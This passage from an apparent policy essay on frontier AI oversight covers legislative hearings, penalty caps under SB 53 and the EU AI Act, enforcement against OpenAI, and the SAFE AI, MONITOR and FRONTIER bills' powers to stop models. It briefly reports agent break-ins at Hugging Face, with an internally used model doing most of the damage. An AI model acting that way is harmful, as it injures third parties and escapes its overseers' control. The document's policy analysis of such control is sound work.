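Witnesses often promise to send information later, so staff should record every promise on the day of the hearing, with a name and a date, and publish which ones the company has kept. The final report should separate what the documents prove from what witnesses claimed without proof. It should also direct each recommendation to someone who can carry it out. For example, it could recommend that California's Attorney General publish how many incident reports led to an investigation, rather than say that "industry should improve monitoring."

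The British government normally has to answer a select committee's report within two months, recommendation by recommendation. *Selective Influence* (Russell and Benton, 2011) studied seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that the government accepted about 40% of their recommendations and carried out a similar share. Many of these were small changes, and ministers may have planned some anyway. Companies have no such duty to respond, but a committee can ask them for written answers on the same timetable and call them back to testify if they miss the deadline.

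Even a revealing hearing may change little. Two months after Claybaugh's admission, the Australian committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. In December 2025 the government chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws. A government may reasonably reject a committee's advice, but it should have to explain why in public. Committee members should ask the same questions again a year later.

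### How hearings go wrong

The easiest failure to spot in a hearing is a member giving a speech instead of asking questions, such as talking for four of her five minutes and ending with "Don't you agree?" Ju Yeon Park's *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023) analysed what House members said in committee hearings between 1997 and 2016, and found that those who made more political statements tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election. This gives members a reason to grandstand, so complaining about it will not stop it. Letting staff counsel question witnesses before members take their turns protects at least some time for questions.

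A second failure is letting the industry in effect choose the witnesses. Signs of this are a panel made up of policy staff, or one with no witness who can contradict them. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, examined about 74,000 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with more than 750,000 witnesses. They found that some kinds of witnesses gave much more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affected whom committees invited. New York's list was more balanced than most because it included companies, critics and officials. A panel of critics alone would be no better than one of companies alone, since former employees can't say what happened after they left.

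Legislators who lack technical staff cannot tell whether a fluent answer is a good one. They ask what AI will do to humanity because they don't know enough to ask about specific evidence, such as a log file. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995 to save money. GAO has since built up a science and technology team, and GAO's covert test shows that it can do original work. But a committee also needs two or three people of its own who can read a system card the night before a hearing. Borrowing these staff from AI companies, or from groups the companies fund, would again let industry choose the evidence.

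### Whether oversight changes conduct

The best-known research on investigations concerns presidents. In *Investigating the President*, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler (2014) combined data on more than 3,500 investigative hearings with opinion polls from 1953 to 2006. They estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. Hearings often happen because a president is already in trouble, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, but a survey experiment supported their conclusion. In a later book with the same main title, they argued that investigations have also led to new laws and pushed presidents to change policy before Congress acted.

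*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) compared federal agency failings that Congress had examined in hearings with similar failings that it had not, and found that the examined failings were less likely to recur. Committees may choose problems that are easier to fix, which could explain some of the difference. Congress also sets agencies' budgets, which gives them a reason to listen that AI companies lack.

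A developer is more likely to respond to its investors, its customers and the threat of a law. Backpage changed its conduct when a committee published its documents, and the stock-market reaction to the toxics inventory suggests that investors punish bad news they can verify. Anthropic is now a listed company, so damaging testimony should hurt it more financially. There is no comparable evidence yet that a hearing has made a frontier developer safer. Within days of Coxon's resignation, and before he had testified anywhere, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Publicity, rather than a hearing, prompted those statements, and they did not commit the three men to anything.

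## Attaching consequences and limiting the regulator's own power

A congressional committee can question a developer and embarrass it, but it cannot fine the company or take a model off the market. Other bodies have those powers. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to bring a civil case, and a court sets the penalty. The European Commission can fine a provider itself, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A court can award damages to someone a model has harmed. The US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can force a company to withdraw a model.

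Regulators in older industries arrange such powers in order of severity. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank supervisor starts with a question, moves to a warning and then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors use the mild steps constantly and the harshest almost never, but the mild ones work only if banks believe harsher ones will follow. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Under SB 53, California can impose no penalty stronger than a fine.

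Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that reviews judge the decision rather than its outcome. A manager who disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing should be able to defend a release that turned out badly, but a manager who ignored a warning without giving a reason should not.

### Fines as a share of revenue

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation for every large developer. New York will cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act ties the cap to company size, at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

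SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. For a developer of that size, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue. In the EU, 3% of revenue would be $15 million, so the higher fixed maximum of €15 million applies, which is about $17 million at $1.15 to the euro. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum falls to 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's rises to $300 million. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to match that.

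The Great American AI Act, the House draft from Obernolte and Trahan, takes a third approach and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.01%) |
| EU AI Act | About $17 million (3.5%) | $300 million (3%) |
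| Great American AI Act draft, a violation lasting 30 days | $30 million (6%) | $30 million (0.3%) |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much it gains from the violation and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the larger developer expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its revenue, and could release it a week early by skipping a safety test it had promised. The extra week would bring in about $19 million in sales. If managers see a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the fine has to exceed $77 million for them to expect to lose money by skipping the test. The EU's maximum fine is high enough, but California's would be too low even if the company were certain to be caught.

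On these figures, critics who call the sanctions too weak to matter are right about SB 53's fine. Its maximum is a thousandth of the property damage that the act treats as a catastrophe. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause went further in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for mandatory, government-set safety standards and arguing that transparency falls short without them. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

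When a fine is small, a published finding against the company could be a much heavier sanction than the fine itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If a court finding that the company had lied about a catastrophic risk lowered the share price by only 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.3 billion. But publication is an unreliable sanction, because investors who want speed may forgive a company for skipping a test.

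Older laws can also cost a company more than SB 53. California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each customer who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. At 400 customers, the total would reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, to give a developer's other duties consequences. It also calls liability the hardest piece to pin down. Liability for damages has no fixed ceiling, but a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion would lose no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $20 billion one. Damages are therefore better suited to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than to catastrophes, which have to be prevented.

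### Enforcement in 2026

The main official actions against OpenAI over its safety conduct have been demands for evidence. California's Attorney General sent the company a subpoena, which can require it to hand over internal messages that never appear in a risk report. If the office sues under SB 53, it would probably have an easier case over the risk assessments allegedly missing for the Astra models than over the agent break-ins.

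The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI is more likely to lead to an order than a fine. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act when a company misleads people about safety. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under that ban. Instead, it obtains an order that binds the company for years and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 order. An order against OpenAI could make voluntary promises about monitoring or outside review enforceable, which would probably do more good than a fine.

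Since 2 August the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. It is unconfirmed what formal requests the office has made since then. An obvious request would be for the messages showing when OpenAI's staff first learned of the German wiki.

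Some states have gone to court on other grounds. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and modelled their case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta. The suit does not concern catastrophic risk, but it suggests that prosecutors prefer laws whose violations they can show to a jury through identifiable victims.

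### Who can stop a model today

None of these cases would stop a dangerous model quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues define a system as under control when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping it still helps, and are held accountable if they fail to. They conclude that at most AI developers, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access, but even that does not include the power to halt a training run.

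That is accurate for reviewers such as METR but too strong for governments, because the Commerce Department and the European Commission can both take a model off the market. Under a useful test from Rosenbacke and colleagues, such powers need a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested. The Commerce Department has used its power, but the public does not know what standard officials would apply next time. The Commission's power has a clear legal basis and a starting date, but nobody will know how many days a recall would take until officials use or rehearse it.

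Their own proposal is a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, whom the company cannot dismiss. The supervisor could halt a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The arrangement could begin as a contract and become law later. A contract would be quicker than a statute, but the most reckless developer could decline to sign.

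### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Three bills before Congress would create a statutory power to stop models. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In November, Trahan released a revised version that adds self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

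Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and that the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which meets Bullock's main objection. The bills differ on who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

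| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The new regulator, by refusing approval | The government, through the Commerce Department |
| On what standard | Safety standards that the government sets | Approval before release; detailed criteria unconfirmed | No binding federal safety standards |
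| When powers start | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

SAFE AI has the better answer on testing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist, and argues that the government should do the assessments until one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. Either approach needs staff. The institute warns that a rule requiring a test before release is only as effective as the testing agency's ability to keep up, and an overloaded office will either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly.

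SAFE AI would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. That is a major decision to leave to an agency, and Congress ought to make at least the central choice itself.

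The 18-month wait is the draft's main weakness. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of its rules would take effect in September 2028. Developers will have released several more generations of models by then. California may move sooner. In November it proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

MONITOR and FRONTIER raise a subtler problem about discretion. MONITOR requires models to be approved, so officials can stop one by doing nothing, and a company that is still waiting has no refusal to challenge. FRONTIER sets no binding standards, so unless the text defines danger precisely elsewhere, the official who can block a model has very little to base the decision on. The lack of standards may therefore be less lenient towards developers than it looks.

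None of the bills is close to passing, and their sponsors will probably have to start again when a new Congress meets in January. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that a separate attempt at a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September.

### Political use of a blocking power

White House tapes from 1971 record President Richard Nixon discussing antitrust suits against the television networks. He told an aide to keep threatening to sue if the threat would improve their coverage more than a suit would. A president could use a power to block AI models in the same way. To get a chatbot to describe him more kindly, or a developer to accept a military contract, he would need only to mention the next safety review. A judge would have no order to examine, as with the government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

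Elections make this worse because the power outlasts the people who created it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp turn in federal policy, from managing AI's risks under President Joe Biden to winning a race against China under Trump. A legislator who trusts the current Commerce Secretary with a broad power should consider how the next one might use it.

This objection is not decisive, because officials could still block a model if the bills were rejected. The government has already done so under a law written for exports. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally lets federal courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The export-control law of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from that review, so companies can challenge them only on much narrower grounds, such as a constitutional claim. A new statute with ordinary court review would therefore constrain officials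 more than current law does, provided it also stopped them from using export controls to get around it.

Limits on a regulator's power can also be too strict, especially when developers write them. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates protested, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A good safeguard should make it hard for a regulator to misuse its power to stop a model, without hindering legitimate use of that power.

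### Six safeguards and what they cost

Suppose government testers find on a Monday that a model due out on Thursday can disable hospital networks, and the Commerce Secretary wants to block its release. Six safeguards could apply to that decision, and existing federal law provides some of them even if a bill doesn't.

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Cost in speed | If the bill omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
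| Published reasons | Blocking an enemy's model, or approving a friend's, on no stated ground | A few hours for a short notice | A company refused approval usually gets brief reasons; the public may get none |
| Court review | Orders that exceed the law or lack evidence | None if the order applies while the judge considers it; otherwise days or weeks | Usually available |
| Expiry dates | An emergency order that becomes permanent through neglect | None at first; officials must redo the work to renew it | No general rule |
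| Reports to the legislature | Favouritism that no single case reveals | Staff time | Committees can ask |
| Protection for officials who disclose | Superiors who bury or rewrite a test result | Little | Federal staff have some; private assessors may have none |
| Separate testers and deciders | Shaping the evidence to fit a decision already made | Perhaps a day to hand over and explain the results | No general rule |

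*Published reasons* need not delay a stop, because the full explanation can follow it. The FDA can halt a drug trial by telephone and then has up to 30 days to send the sponsor a written explanation. An AI regulator could immediately publish a two-sentence notice naming the model, the type of danger and the legal power used, then add fuller reasons within two weeks. Some details would stay secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly suggest letting officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence.

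Court review does not delay a stop order if the order takes effect first. A judge could read the test results in private within a week and decide whether they support the order. Judges are poorly placed to decide how dangerous a model is, but they can recognise when an official has no evidence or has treated two similar models differently. If the official was wrong, the company bears the loss, and a week's delay can cost it tens of millions of dollars.

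*Expiry dates* limit a regulator's power less than they appear to. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry works better for a single order than for a whole statute, because renewing a 30-day stop on one model requires fresh evidence about that model, while Congress can renew a law out of general anxiety.

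Reports to the legislature should list every model that officials delayed, its developer, and the length of the delay. They should also include informal requests for delay, since the Nixon tactic produces no formal orders. If one developer waited 60 days on average and its rivals waited 12, a committee could ask officials to explain the difference.

*Protection for officials* who blow the whistle could be lost by accident in a new AI law. The air marshal Robert MacLean won his case because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure to the press. A new AI law will almost certainly make developers' submissions confidential, and a broad confidentiality clause could be such a statute. An official who found that a superior had altered a test result would then lose protection for telling a journalist, even if the disclosure revealed very little about the model. Congress could avoid this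 by limiting the clause to trade secrets and dangerous technical detail. Where private organisations do the testing, as under MONITOR and FRONTIER, their employees need protection too.

The bills visibly differ on one safeguard, the separation of testers from deciders. MONITOR and FRONTIER put testing outside the government, so a Commerce official who wanted a particular result would have to pressure an independent organisation. Under SAFE AI, CAISI's evaluators would work in the department whose secretary makes the decisions. Giving the head of CAISI a fixed term, and requiring CAISI to send its findings to Congress and the secretary at the same time, would make the findings harder to rewrite while keeping most of the benefit of government testing.

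How the bills treat the other five is mostly unconfirmed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and limits the emergency power to a "serious and immediate danger", but does not explain what process a company would get. Expiry dates and regular reports to Congress are the most important things to look for in the bills' texts, because no general law will supply them if the bills omit them.

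In the hospital case, these safeguards would delay the stop by a day at most, and an emergency rule could let the secretary act on the testers' first summary. Approvals are harder to protect from delay, because under a licensing law every safeguard adds work before a harmless model can be released. Under FDA rules, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the agency objects. A similar deadline for AI models would prevent officials from blocking a release by staying silent. But an understaffed agency might let a model through because it hadn't finished testing by the deadline, so Congress would have to pay for enough testers to meet it.
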